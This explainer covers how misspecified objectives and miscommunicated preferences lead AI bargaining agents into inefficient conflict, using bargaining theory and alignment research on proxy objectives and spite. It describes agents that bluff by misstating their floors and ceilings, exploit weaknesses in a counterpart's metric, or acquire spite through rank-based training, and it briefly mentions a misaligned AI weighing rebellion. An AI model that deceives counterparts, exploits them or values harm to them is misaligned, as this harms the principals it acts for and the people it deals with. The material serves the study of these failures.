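# How misspecified and miscommunicated preferences cause inefficient conflict between AI agents

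## What counts as inefficient conflict, and where preferences get lost

Inefficient conflict between AI agents is a failure of bargaining or cooperation among software systems that act for different people or firms. The agents reach one outcome when everyone concerned would have preferred another that was available. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of advanced agents as still fairly rare, but already doing tasks such as trading million-dollar assets. The theory of such conflict comes from the economics of bargaining, political science research on war, and AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want from them.

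The sale of a second-hand bicycle illustrates most of what the theory needs. The seller will take no less than 40, and the buyer will pay no more than 60. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. At 47 the seller gains 7 and the buyer 13, and at 55 the seller gains 15 and the buyer 5. The two gains always add up to 20, so together they lose 20 if the sale falls through.

Suppose the seller and the buyer each hand the bargaining to an AI system. The seller and the buyer are the principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf another party acts, and the AI systems are their agents. An agent's objective is what it actually pursues. Where an argument needs numbers, theorists write the objective as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. Saying that an agent "prefers" one outcome to another means only that its objective gives the first a higher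 number. A party's reservation value is the worst deal it still prefers to no deal, which is 40 for the seller and 60 for the buyer. The bargaining range is the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal or to a fight.

### Inefficient does not mean unfair

The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which no party can gain without another losing. Every price between 40 and 60 lies on it, because raising the price from 47 to 55, for example, gives the seller exactly what it takes from the buyer. An outcome is inefficient when some other available outcome is better for every party. Failing to reach a deal is inefficient, and so lies off the frontier, because both principals prefer a price of 47 or 55 to no deal.

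An outcome can be efficient even if it is unfair or bad for one principal. A price of 41 is efficient, although it gives the buyer 19 of the 20 in surplus. If a careless buyer's agent accepts a price of 65 by mistake, that outcome is also efficient. The buyer should have walked away, but no other outcome would have been better for both sides.

An agreement can also be inefficient, which is easier to miss. Most negotiations cover more than a price. Suppose both principals would like the handover on Friday, but the agents settle on a price of 50 and a Monday handover. Both principals would have preferred the same price with a Friday handover. In simulated negotiations that *Mind or Message?* (2026) scored against the Pareto frontier, the agents reached agreement 96.2% of the time, but only 0.7% of their deals were Pareto optimal. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence of efficiency.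 Waste during the negotiation also counts as inefficiency. If the agents agree on 50 only after delay has cost each side 3, each principal gains 7 instead of 10.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a mixed-motive setting, where the parties' objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed. This includes lawsuits and wars, but also cases where nobody attacks anybody, such as an exhausted fishing ground or a deadlocked sale. The definition excludes settings with completely opposed objectives because one side's gain is always the other's loss, so no outcome can be worse for both sides than another.

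Their frontier is a slightly stricter test than whether there is another outcome that *everyone* prefers. If the buyer prefers Friday and the seller doesn't care about the day, a Monday handover is off the frontier, even though the seller wouldn't gain from switching to Friday. When money can change hands, this difference mostly disappears, because the buyer can add 1 to the price in return for Friday, and then both gain.

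Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022) applies nearly the same idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It defines costly conflict as inefficiency "ex post", meaning judged by how things turned out. A seller who holds out for 58 may be taking a sensible gamble given what she knows, but if the buyer leaves, the outcome is still inefficient. Clifton concedes that the definition does not single out the especially bad conflicts. This is a real drawback, because it puts an unsold bicycle and a war in the same category. But the broad definition also provides a common measure for cases that have the same structure.

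People also fall short of the frontier. VoxEU's *The losses from failed negotiations* estimates that 17–24% of used-car negotiations fail despite gains from trade. A few lost deals therefore do not show that AI agents bargain worse than the people they replace.

### Whose preferences give the verdict

When agents act on behalf of principals, "everyone concerned" could mean the agents or the principals. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) assigns each group its own payoffs for the same choices, so an outcome can count as a failure for one group but not the other.

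Suppose the seller's agent works with a floor of 65. No price then satisfies both agents' objectives, so walking away is efficient by those objectives, but by the principals' preferences it forfeits a gain of 20. Conversely, if both agents' objectives penalise every message, forty rounds of haggling before they settle on 50 are wasteful by those objectives but not by the preferences of the principals, who lose nothing from the messages.

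The agents' objectives explain what the agents do, but whether the outcome is a loss that matters depends on the principals' preferences. An experiment that scores agents only against the payoffs in their prompts therefore cannot detect a loss of the 65 kind, which appears only when the outcome is scored against the principals' preferences.

### Four links from a wish to a reading

Between what the seller wants and what the buyer's agent takes her to want, her preferences pass through four links.

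**From person to instruction.** The seller types "try to get at least 50". She hopes for 50 but would accept 40. She would also take less for cash today, but she didn't think to mention it. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that perfectly translating a developer's intent into a formal objective is practically impossible. Their argument is about developers, but a user who types one line into a phone is unlikely to do better.

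**From instruction to objective.** Maier and colleagues also claim that training produces systematic deviations from the intended objective, however good the specification is. A model can only approximate the ideal behaviour, it learns from limited data, and the training procedure stops short of the best fit. An agent may thus treat "at least 50" as an absolute floor, or settle too early because its training favoured agreeable answers. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) considers agents that do try to do what their overseers want. It lists misunderstandings of "cooperation-relevant preferences" among the ways these agents could still end up in conflict that the overseers would reject. How much a lost sale would hurt is one such preference.

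The link repeats whenever an agent passes part of the job to another agent, and Hammond and colleagues warn that goals can become distorted along such chains. Their closest measurement is of facts rather than goals. They had GPT-3.5, now an old language model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested how well it could still answer factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Instructions might survive better if agents aren't asked to restyle them.

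Misspecification is a difference between an agent's objective and its principal's preferences. A proxy objective stands in for those preferences but matches them only in part. A poor instruction can lead to misspecification, and an agent that takes up an instruction incorrectly produces it directly. An agent with the right objective can still fail through incompetence. Sourbut and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes the wrong road because it cannot work out the best one.

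**From agent to message.** When the seller's agent communicates with the other side, it can misstate the floor, leave out that Friday would be welcome, or keep quiet on purpose, since announcing a floor of 40 invites an offer of 41. Most of what bargainers say is cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs.

**From message to reading.** The buyer's agent can misread even a truthful message. It may take "50 would be fair" for the lowest acceptable price, or discount an honest statement as a bluff. Hammond and colleagues cite the classic case of a good used car that stays unsold because the buyer cannot trust the seller's word about its condition, even though the seller is willing to disclose it. Human negotiators also often make what psychologists call the fixed-pie error. They assume that whatever benefits the other side must hurt their own, so they overlook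 the points on which both sides want the same thing.

Miscommunication between agents occurs when one agent fails to convey preferences or the other misreads them. A bad instruction is also miscommunication, but between principal and agent. In a two-party sale, the seller's preferences pass through four links to reach the buyer's agent, and the buyer's preferences pass through four in the other direction, so the sale can go wrong in eight places. A deadlock looks the same from outside whichever link failed. To locate the fault, a researcher needs to know what the person wanted, what she wrote, what her agent pursued, what it sent, and how the other agent interpreted it, and field data rarely contain all five.

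### Why rational agents can still fail to agree

Faulty links do not explain every lost deal. Political scientists faced the same puzzle in wars between states. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 10. Each expects 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40. Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) shows that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, and examines what could keep rational leaders from finding one.

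Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni extend Fearon's answer to AI in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022) and the posts that follow it. They assume that agents maximise expected utility, meaning that they choose whatever has the best average payoff by their own beliefs, and trace conflict between such agents to four causes. The first is private information that its holder has no incentive, or no means, to disclose. For example, a seller who does not know the most a buyer will pay risks refusal by asking for a higher price. The second is the inability to commit to a peaceful settlement, even when both sides would like to. The third is miscoordination, in which the agents make incompatible demands even though acceptable settlements exist. The fourth is that at least one agent is no worse off from conflict by its own preferences, for instance because it values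 harm to its counterpart for its own sake. This last kind of conflict is not inefficient by the agents' own objectives. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argue informally that the list is exhaustive, apart from a few implausible edge cases.

Indivisible goods, Fearon's third explanation, fit the scheme awkwardly. In a footnote, Clifton denies that the outcome is inefficient when rational agents fight because a good is indivisible. His main text, however, uses an indivisible holy site to illustrate the inability to commit. Two countries could draw lots for the site, but without a binding commitment the loser has no reason to concede. His appendix lists indivisibility as a separate cause of inefficiency when the parties cannot draw lots. Whether a fight over an indivisible good is inefficient depends on whether a lottery counts as an available outcome.

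A commitment is a binding restriction on one's own later actions that others can believe. Suppose that the buyer must pay before the seller ships. If the seller's agent would gain by keeping the money and shipping nothing, the buyer's agent cannot trust its promise to ship and refuses to pay first, so a sale that both principals want does not take place. An escrow service or an enforceable contract would allow the sale to go ahead. Hammond and colleagues point out that the ability to make commitments also makes threats more effective, because an extortionist earns more when the victim is certain that he will carry them out.

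More commitment power does nothing for miscoordination and can bring it about. Let each agent choose, before it learns the other's choice, between staying flexible and binding itself to a tough price. Two flexible agents split the difference at 50. The principals' gains, seller first, are then:

| | Buyer's agent flexible | Buyer's agent insists on 45 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's agent flexible** | 10, 10 | 5, 15 |
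| **Seller's agent insists on 55** | 15, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the seller's agent puts the chance that its counterpart insists at 30%, insisting is worth 10.5 on average and flexibility 8.5. Insisting is the better choice whenever that chance is below one half. The buyer's agent can reason the same way, and if both insist, they lose the 20. This can happen even when neither objective contains an error and each agent knows both reservation values exactly, because neither knows the other's commitments. Clifton suggests conditional commitments as a partial remedy, such as a clause that sends clashing demands to a further round of bargaining.

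Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" only for agents that share one goal, while Clifton also uses it for bargainers with different goals. In an experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one GPT-3.5 model on US driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The researchers deliberately gave the models conflicting conventions, so the experiment shows that such a conflict can cause miscoordination but doesn't measure how often this happens on roads.

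Specification errors affect all four causes of conflict, but unequally. They can create conflict-prone preferences when an agent learns in training a taste for harm or risk that its principal does not share. Clifton argues that such preferences aggravate the other three causes because they shrink the set of deals that an agent prefers to conflict. Errors also undermine the usual remedy for private information, which is for an agent to prove its floor to the other side, because an agent with the wrong floor will prove the wrong number. They can also create a commitment problem. A shopkeeper who depends on returning customers has no wish to cheat, but if her agent's objective counts only the money from today's sale, a careful counterpart should not believe the agent's promise to ship. Miscoordination depends least on error. A misplaced floor leaves fewer compatible demands, but the two agents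 in the table lost the sale even with correct objectives.

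## Theory of how a wrong objective prevents a deal

Suppose two agents know each other's objectives exactly and make a deal whenever one exists that is better than no deal under both objectives. These agents never misread each other or bluff, so any loss to their principals must come from the objectives themselves.

### Two errors that are harmless apart

The bicycle seller would still accept as little as 40, and the buyer would still pay up to 60. If only the seller's agent is wrong, with a floor of 55, the agents can settle anywhere from 55 to 60. If only the buyer's agent is wrong, with a ceiling of 50, they can settle anywhere from 40 to 50. If both are wrong, there is no sale, because the seller's agent refuses anything under 55 and the buyer's agent refuses anything over 50.

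In general, let s be the seller's true floor and b the buyer's true ceiling, so that the surplus is b − s. The seller's agent overstates the floor by e, and the buyer's agent understates the ceiling by f. They can agree only if

s + e ≤ b − f, which is the same as e + f ≤ b − s.

The sale therefore fails when the two errors add up to more than the surplus. Here the errors total 15 + 10 = 25, and the surplus is 20.

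Errors are most likely to prevent deals with a small surplus. Suppose that each error is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 15, independently of the other. With a surplus of 20, neither error can stop a sale alone, but together they stop 22% of sales. With a surplus of 10, they stop 78%. A seller who tests her agent only against buyers' agents with correct ceilings could easily conclude that her agent's error does no harm.

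The rule follows from the definitions, so it needs no experiment. But it covers only the sales that the errors make impossible. Agents that don't know each other's limits can miss a deal even when e + f is smaller than the surplus.

An overstated floor can even benefit the seller. If the agents split the difference between 55 and 60, the error raises the price from 50 to 57.50. This is one reason a principal might deliberately overstate a floor.

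Errors in the other direction lead agents to accept deals that their principals would refuse. A seller's agent with a floor of 30 may accept 35, which leaves the seller 5 worse off than keeping the bicycle. Errors can also offset each other in the sum and still hurt a principal. If the seller's agent has a floor of 65 and the buyer's agent a ceiling of 70, then e is 25, f is −10, and their sum is 15. The agents can agree, but at a price of 67 the buyer loses 7.

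Sometimes agents make a deal that leaves both principals worse off. Suppose a seller needs at least 60 and a buyer will pay at most 40, so no sale should happen. If the seller's agent uses a floor of 50 and the buyer's agent uses a ceiling of 55, they may settle on 52. This agreement is inefficient because the seller loses 8 and the buyer loses 12 compared with no deal.

### Agreement on the wrong terms

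An objective that misstates how much each issue matters can lead to an inefficient agreement instead of a failed sale.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a computing budget of processor time (X) and storage (Y), and each gets nothing without a deal. Ana values all of X at 8 and all of Y at 2. Ben values all of X at 2 and all of Y at 8. But both of their agents value all of X at 5 and all of Y at 5.

| Division | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Total | Score by each agent's objective |
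|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each issue split in half | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Ana takes X, Ben takes Y | 8 | 8 | 16 | 5 |
| Ana takes Y, Ben takes X | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The agents may well split each issue in half, for a total of 10, although trading would give 16. Better bargaining skills would not help them, because their objectives give all three divisions the same score, so each division is efficient by those objectives.

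The weights don't have to be exact. If Ana's agent used 6 for X and 4 for Y, and Ben's agent used 4 and 6, they would still find the trade, because each would put more weight on the issue its principal cares about more. If both agents had these weights reversed, they would trade in the wrong direction, with Ana getting Y and Ben getting X. Each agent would score the deal at 6, but it would be worth only 2 to each principal. The agents could reach this deal quickly and without dispute.

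### A partial objective pursued to the limit

Leaving an issue out of an agent's objective is worse than giving it too little weight. If the objective of Ben's agent contains only X, the agent will give up all of Y for a little more X, even though Ben values Y four times as much as X.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about objectives that omit something the principal cares about. In its model, the principal cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The agent keeps changing the world to increase a proxy objective that covers only J of the L attributes. If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because as long as any of it remains, the agent can convert a little of it into an attribute the proxy covers.

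This need not be a disaster. A second theorem gives two conditions under which it is:

- For every utility level u, the feasible states that are worth at least u to the principal form a compact set. Loosely, if the agent pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, the principal's utility eventually falls arbitrarily low, regardless of which attributes the proxy objective includes or what algorithm the agent uses. The compactness condition is also necessary. Without it, an agent can pursue some proxy objective to the limit while the principal's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. The condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. The more the agent has already raised an attribute, the less the principal gains from each further unit of resources put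 into it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16, and that the system's proxy objective covers only revenue and engagement. As the system moves resources towards these two, the total first rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes equal 5. But the proxy objective can still increase, so the system continues. If no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and nothing for the other two. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start. The loss stops there only because of this floor, which is why the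 theorem needs an attribute that can fall a long way.

The model has no second agent, so applying it to bargaining is an extrapolation. But it is easy to construct a bargaining example with the same kind of loss. Suppose the seller's agent has an objective that covers only the price of the bicycle. Delivering the bicycle would make the seller 15 worse off, in time and trouble, and the buyer 2 better off. The seller's agent agrees to deliver in return for a price of 51 instead of 50. The seller ends up 4 worse off than with no sale, and the buyer gains 11. Both would have preferred a price of 48 without delivery, which would give the seller a gain of 8 and the buyer a gain of 12.

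In the delivery example, a single concession was enough to cause a loss, because the agent had no reason to resist it. Unbounded losses are unlikely in a single sale, because a negotiation ends after a few rounds, long before an agent has optimised anything to the limit.

An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives a small reward for an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the real goal. In its main example, the real goal carries a large reward, but reaching it commits the agent to a very long time in an ordinary state. An agent that maximises average reward therefore stays at the instrumental goal, where the average is higher. By analogy, an agent rewarded for every concession it extracts might keep bargaining and never close a deal.

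Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies work within their model. The first is to hold every attribute the proxy objective omits at its starting value, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. A bargaining agent would then leave delivery, warranty and every other term its principal hasn't mentioned at the default. The second is for the principal to revise the proxy at regular intervals so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees an improvement only if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the principal to react, and a principal has little time to react when two agents exchange forty offers in a minute.

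### Several optimisers at once

When several agents pursue proxy objectives, they can cause harm that none of them would cause alone. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) classifies such failures and gives toy models of them. In one model, each agent raises its own variable, and everyone benefits from the total until it crosses a threshold that no agent can see. With three agents, a threshold of 10 and each variable set to 3, the total and every agent's true payoff are 9. One agent can move to 4 without harm, but if two do, the total reaches 11 and every payoff drops to −11. Here, as with the misstated floor and ceiling, one agent's excess does no damage until another agent adds its own.

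In a different model, agents waste funds competing for a resource. They bid for shares of a fixed resource and can use only their remaining funds to exploit it. If two agents with funds of 10 both bid 4, each gets half the resource and has 6 left. If both had bid 1, each would still have got half and would have 9 left. Manheim points out that agents who fail to coordinate can overspend in this way even when they share goals.

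Manheim also considers an opponent that knows where a victim's metric is unreliable and steers the victim there. In the bicycle sale, a buyer's agent that notices the seller's agent is indifferent to delivery can ask for delivery, then for assembly, then for a year of free repairs. Some safety proposals make agents optimise less hard, such as by picking at random among the better options. Manheim thinks this can prevent accidental over-optimisation but does not protect an agent from exploitation.

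Manheim's models show that such failures are possible. They do not prove anything about agents in general, and he does not estimate how often real systems meet the models' conditions.

### Preferences that make fighting cheaper

None of the agents discussed so far wants to hurt another. Conflict-prone preferences such as spite change how an agent compares a deal with a fight. Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* provides the baseline for measuring that change.

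Two parties dispute a prize of size 1. In a settlement, party 1 receives a share x and party 2 receives 1 − x. In a fight, party 1 wins the whole prize with probability p, and the parties bear costs c₁ and c₂. Party 1 expects p − c₁ from a fight, so it prefers settling for any x above that. Party 2 expects 1 − p − c₂, so it prefers settling for any x below p + c₂. The bargaining range, where both prefer to settle, runs from p − c₁ to p + c₂ and has width c₁ + c₂. Changing p shifts the range but doesn't change its width, unless the range is cut off at 0 or 1. In the territorial dispute described earlier, with even odds and costs of 0.1 each, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6.

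Fearon proves that this range exists under three assumptions: there is a true probability of victory, even if the parties estimate it differently; neither party likes gambling over the stakes; and the prize is divisible. Powell (2006) disputes that indivisible stakes would eliminate the range. The parties must also experience the costs of fighting as losses, which excludes parties that enjoy fighting for its own sake.

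Spite weakens that last condition. Let each agent subtract a times the other's payoff from its own. A settlement is then worth x − a(1 − x) to agent 1, and a fight is worth (p − c₁) − a(1 − p − c₂). Agent 1 prefers the settlement if

x > p − (c₁ − a·c₂)/(1 + a).

The same steps for agent 2 give

x < p + (c₂ − a·c₁)/(1 + a).

Subtracting the lower limit from the upper one gives the new width:

(c₁ + c₂)(1 − a)/(1 + a).

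With a = 0.5 and costs of 0.1 each, the width of the range falls from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.5/1.5, or about 0.067. At even odds, the range shrinks from 0.40–0.60 to about 0.47–0.53. The range disappears at a = 1.

The factor 1 − a appears because each agent counts the other's costs as a benefit, which offsets part of its own costs. The division by 1 + a appears because each agent now values a larger share both for what it gains and for what the other loses, so a smaller slice of the prize makes up for the costs of a fight. If only one agent is spiteful, the width is (c₁ + c₂)/(1 + a), or about 0.133 in the example.

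Spite of this strength doesn't cause a fight by itself, because the narrow range still contains deals, but it makes other errors more dangerous. Suppose agent 1 puts its chance of winning at 0.55, while agent 2 puts agent 1's chance at 0.45. Without spite, agent 1 demands at least 0.45 and agent 2 concedes up to 0.55, so they can still settle. With a = 0.5, agent 1 demands at least 0.517 and agent 2 concedes at most 0.483, so no deal is acceptable to both.

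The derivation is exact for agents that subtract a fixed fraction, a, of each other's payoffs, but with real spite the fraction may not be fixed. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. For example, a vengeful agent's a may be zero until it believes that someone has wronged it.

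**Risk-seeking.** Suppose an agent values a share x of a prize at x². An even chance of winning the whole prize is worth 0.5 to it, but an equal split is worth only 0.25. If fighting gives each side an even chance of winning and reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, a fight is worth 0.4 to this agent. It therefore needs a share of more than 0.63 to prefer a settlement, but a risk-neutral opponent will concede at most 0.6. One risk-seeking agent is thus enough to rule out every fixed division. Two such agents would both do better to toss a coin for the prize than to fight, since the toss is worth 0.5 to each, provided that the loser can be relied on to accept the result.

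Risk aversion has the opposite effect. As Fearon notes, it widens the bargaining range, and if both sides are risk-averse, a range exists even when fighting costs nothing. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes using this for safety. Roughly, a misaligned but risk-averse AI would cooperate with people when it thinks it is more likely to be paid for cooperating than to rebel successfully.

**Unforgivingness.** Clifton describes an agent that would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept any deal except the one it prefers. If agent 1 insists on a share of 0.55 and agent 2 will concede no more than 0.45, they fight, although every division between 0.4 and 0.6 would leave both principals better off than fighting. The agents behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, though neither chose to make one. Clifton considers complete unforgivingness and pure spite unlikely,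 and treats them as the extremes of a spectrum.

### How training could produce spite

Few developers would want a spiteful agent, but they might create one by accident. The best-understood way this could happen is through training that rewards relative performance. Suppose two agents each have 10 points, and one can give up 1 point to make the other lose 3. This move lowers the agent's own score to 9, so a developer who keeps the agents with the highest absolute scores selects against it. But the move also puts the agent ahead, 9 to 7, so a developer who keeps whichever agent comes first selects for it.

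If an agent's reward is its margin over a single rival, the reward equals its own score minus the rival's. The weight on the rival's score is then a = 1, the value at which the bargaining range disappears. If the reward is the margin over the average of ten rivals, the weight on each rival is only 0.1, and the range between two such agents keeps 82% of its width.

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld describes the same incentive in tournaments. A participant who cares about rank would accept a small loss to inflict a large, undetectable one on an opponent. The incentive weakens as the number of participants grows, but it can stay strong between two leading contenders that recognise each other. Prizes for only the top few places also encourage gambling. An entry with a far lower average score but a 10% chance of first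 place can then be worth more than one that reliably finishes between tenth and twentieth.

That ranking rewards harmful moves is a matter of arithmetic. That an agent trained this way would come to value harm for its own sake, and keep doing so after training, is a conjecture. Macé and colleagues say that it is very unclear how an AI's goals will depend on its training environment if alignment fails. They suggest three further routes, all of them also conjectural:

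- Spite may work as a commitment device. Opponents may give in more readily to an agent that they believe will bear large costs in a conflict.
- Agents may copy it from people, who often retaliate when it does them no good. Hammond and colleagues add that human data could also pass on self-serving judgements of what is fair.
- It may result from poor generalisation. Suppose that agents learn to cooperate under the threat of permanent punishment for a single betrayal. If nobody betrays anyone during training, the punishment never happens, and nothing in training corrects its excessive harshness.

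Evolutionary biology offers some support for the link with relative performance. *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* explains that harming others can spread even when it also harms oneself, because an individual who does poorly still wins if its opponent does worse. But spite spreads only if the harm falls disproportionately on individuals who aren't spiteful, and training that ranks agents may not meet that condition.

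Experiments with language models have so far shown behaviour related to spite, but not spite itself. Hammond and colleagues report work by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in which populations of language models played a repeated cooperation game and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Claude populations cooperated about 80–90% of the time, while cooperation among GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined. The result shows that dispositions can differ between models and change under selection, but it does not show spite, because an agent can stop cooperating without wanting to harm others.

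The same caution applies to *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), which trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to maximise its own reward in a bargaining game against a larger model that did not learn. After roughly 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one, whose reward fell. The small model profited from this, so selfishness is enough to explain its behaviour, without spite. When trained the same way against opponents that reciprocated, it learned to cooperate. A test for spite would have to let an agent harm another at a net loss to itself, with no later advantage.

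The uncertainty about goals matters less for prevention, because some of the precautions take little effort. Macé and colleagues propose selecting agents by absolute performance, replacing zero-sum games in training where other tasks teach the same skills, and filtering spiteful examples out of human data. When a tournament needs a ranking, Oesterheld suggests splitting the participants into two groups. Each agent plays only against the other group but is ranked only within its own, so it has nothing to gain from an opponent's losses. The ranking is less precise, since each agent meets only about half as many opponents.

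Removing an agent's spite may also weaken its bargaining position. If other agents know it isn't spiteful, they have less to fear from refusing its demands and may make it worse offers. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because other agents may not know how spiteful their counterpart is. They also want agents to remain able to punish uncooperative behaviour when this deters it, and say that distinguishing such punishment from spite will require better tests.

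## Theory of hidden and misstated preferences

Suppose now that both agents in the bicycle sale have the correct objectives, so the seller's agent will accept no less than 40 and the buyer's agent will pay no more than 60. They can still fail to agree, because each knows only its own limit.

### Bluffs, misreadings and messages that nobody can believe

An agent may misstate a preference to get a better deal. Suppose a seller would accept as little as 40 and a buyer would pay as much as 60, so a deal creates a surplus of 20. If the seller's agent claims a floor of 55 and the buyer's agent believes it, they may settle on 57, which gives the seller 17 of the 20. But the buyer's agent can also bluff, by claiming a ceiling of 45. If both stick to their claims until one of them leaves, their principals lose the whole surplus.

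An honest message can also prevent a deal if the recipient misreads it. Suppose the seller's agent writes that it turned down 30 this morning, meaning that 30 is too low. The buyer's agent takes 30 as the seller's floor, adds 5 to be safe, and makes a final offer of 35. The seller's agent refuses because the true floor is 40, even though both principals would have preferred a sale at 45. The misreading prevents the sale only because the offer is final. With one more round, the seller's agent could have asked for 45 and corrected the estimate. If the buyer's agent had instead overestimated the floor at 50 and offered 55, the sale would have gone through, and the only harm would have been the buyer paying more than necessary.

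A listener can understand an honest message and still have no reason to believe it. Suppose the buyer's agent makes a single final offer and thinks that floors of 10 and 40 are equally likely. An offer of 41 always succeeds and gains 19. An offer of 11 gains 49 half the time, or 24.5 on average, so the buyer's agent offers 11 and loses the sale whenever the floor is 40. A seller's agent with a floor of 40 would like to prevent this by announcing its floor. But an agent with a floor of 10 would make the same announcement to raise the price from 11 to 41, so the buyer's agent can't learn anything about the floor from it.

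Clearer language would have prevented the misreading. It does nothing about the bluffs or the unbelievable message, which result from the agents' incentives.

### A limit on every bargaining procedure

Different rules would have saved the sale in the last example. At a fixed price of 50, both kinds of seller would have sold. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether some procedure could secure every worthwhile sale, and proved that under fairly general assumptions none can. They assume that:

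- One seller owns a single indivisible object, and one buyer may pay money for it.
- Each party knows its own valuation and treats the other's as a random draw. The two draws are independent, and every value within a known interval is possible (formally, the probability density is continuous and positive there).
- The two intervals overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a worthwhile deal exists.
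- Both parties are risk-neutral, and the object's value to them doesn't depend on how much money they have.

A procedure is incentive-compatible if each party does best by reporting its valuation honestly when the other does. It is individually rational if each party, knowing its own valuation, expects no loss from taking part. It is ex post efficient if the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. The theorem is that no procedure can have all three properties unless an outsider pays a subsidy.

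This result about honest reporting also covers haggling, auctions and every other bargaining game. For any equilibrium of such a game, meaning a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own, a coordinator could ask both agents for their valuations in confidence and then play those strategies for them. An agent that gained by lying to the coordinator would also have gained by playing the original game differently, which contradicts equilibrium. Economists call this the revelation principle. It also means that the theorem still applies when a confidential intermediary or encryption hides each agent's valuation from the other, because these tools don't check that the valuation is true.

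An efficient procedure can need more money to keep both sides honest than the trade generates. In an example with prices in hundreds, the bicycle seller's floor is 0.4, the buyer's ceiling is 0.6, and each limit was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Under an efficient procedure, a seller with floor t sells with probability 1 − t, the chance that the buyer's ceiling is higher. A seller whose floor is lower by a small amount d could imitate her and earn d more on every sale. To keep the lower-floor seller honest, the procedure must let her expect about d(1 − t) more than the other seller. Adding up these increments from a floor of 1 down to her own floor s gives (1 − s)²/2, which averages 1/6 across all sellers. Buyers must receive 1/6 on average for the same reason. The procedure must therefore give the two sides a total of 1/3 on average, but the average gain from trade is only 1/6.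 An outsider would have to pay in at least the remaining 1/6.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result depends on which valuations are possible. In one of their examples, the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, all with equal probability. Selling at 2 whenever both are willing then captures every gain from trade. If all the values in between are also possible, however small their probability, no procedure captures every gain. The result also requires doubt about whether a mutually acceptable deal exists. If everyone knows that the seller's floor is below 50 and the buyer's ceiling is above it, a fixed price of 50 always works.

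### How much the agents lose

Chatterjee and Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983) analyses a game in which a buyer and a seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise the seller keeps the object.

Honesty is not an equilibrium of this game. If the buyer's agent always bids its true ceiling, a seller's agent with a floor of 0.4 can expect to gain 0.09 by asking for 0.4 and 0.12 by asking for 0.6. A developer could build an agent that cannot bluff, but the agent's principal could get the same advantage by giving it an inflated floor.

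In the uniform case, with s as the true floor and b as the true ceiling, there is an equilibrium in which

ask = (2/3)s + 1/4 and bid = (2/3)b + 1/12.

The buyer's formula comes from a trade-off. The asks are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. If the buyer's agent raises its bid x slightly, it wins some extra sales, each worth b − x, but pays half of the increase on every sale it would have made anyway. The two effects balance when b − x = (x − 1/4)/2, which gives the formula above. The seller's formula follows the same way.

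The bid reaches the ask only if b − s is at least 1/4. For the bicycle, the seller's agent asks for 51.7 and the buyer's agent bids 48.3, so there is no sale, even though both objectives are exactly right and neither agent has made a mistake.

Across all pairs, the average gain falls from 1/6 to 9/64, about 84% of what was possible. The agents miss 7 in every 16 worthwhile sales, but these are the ones with the smallest surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that in the uniform case, no equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining game does better without a subsidy. They also describe a version with the same result in which the agents report their true limits to a coordinator, who permits a sale only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The agents gain nothing by lying under these rules, but the rules block some sales that both principals want.

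Specification errors add to this loss. If e is again the overstatement of the floor and f the understatement of the ceiling, agents that use these formulas trade only if

b − s ≥ 1/4 + e + f.

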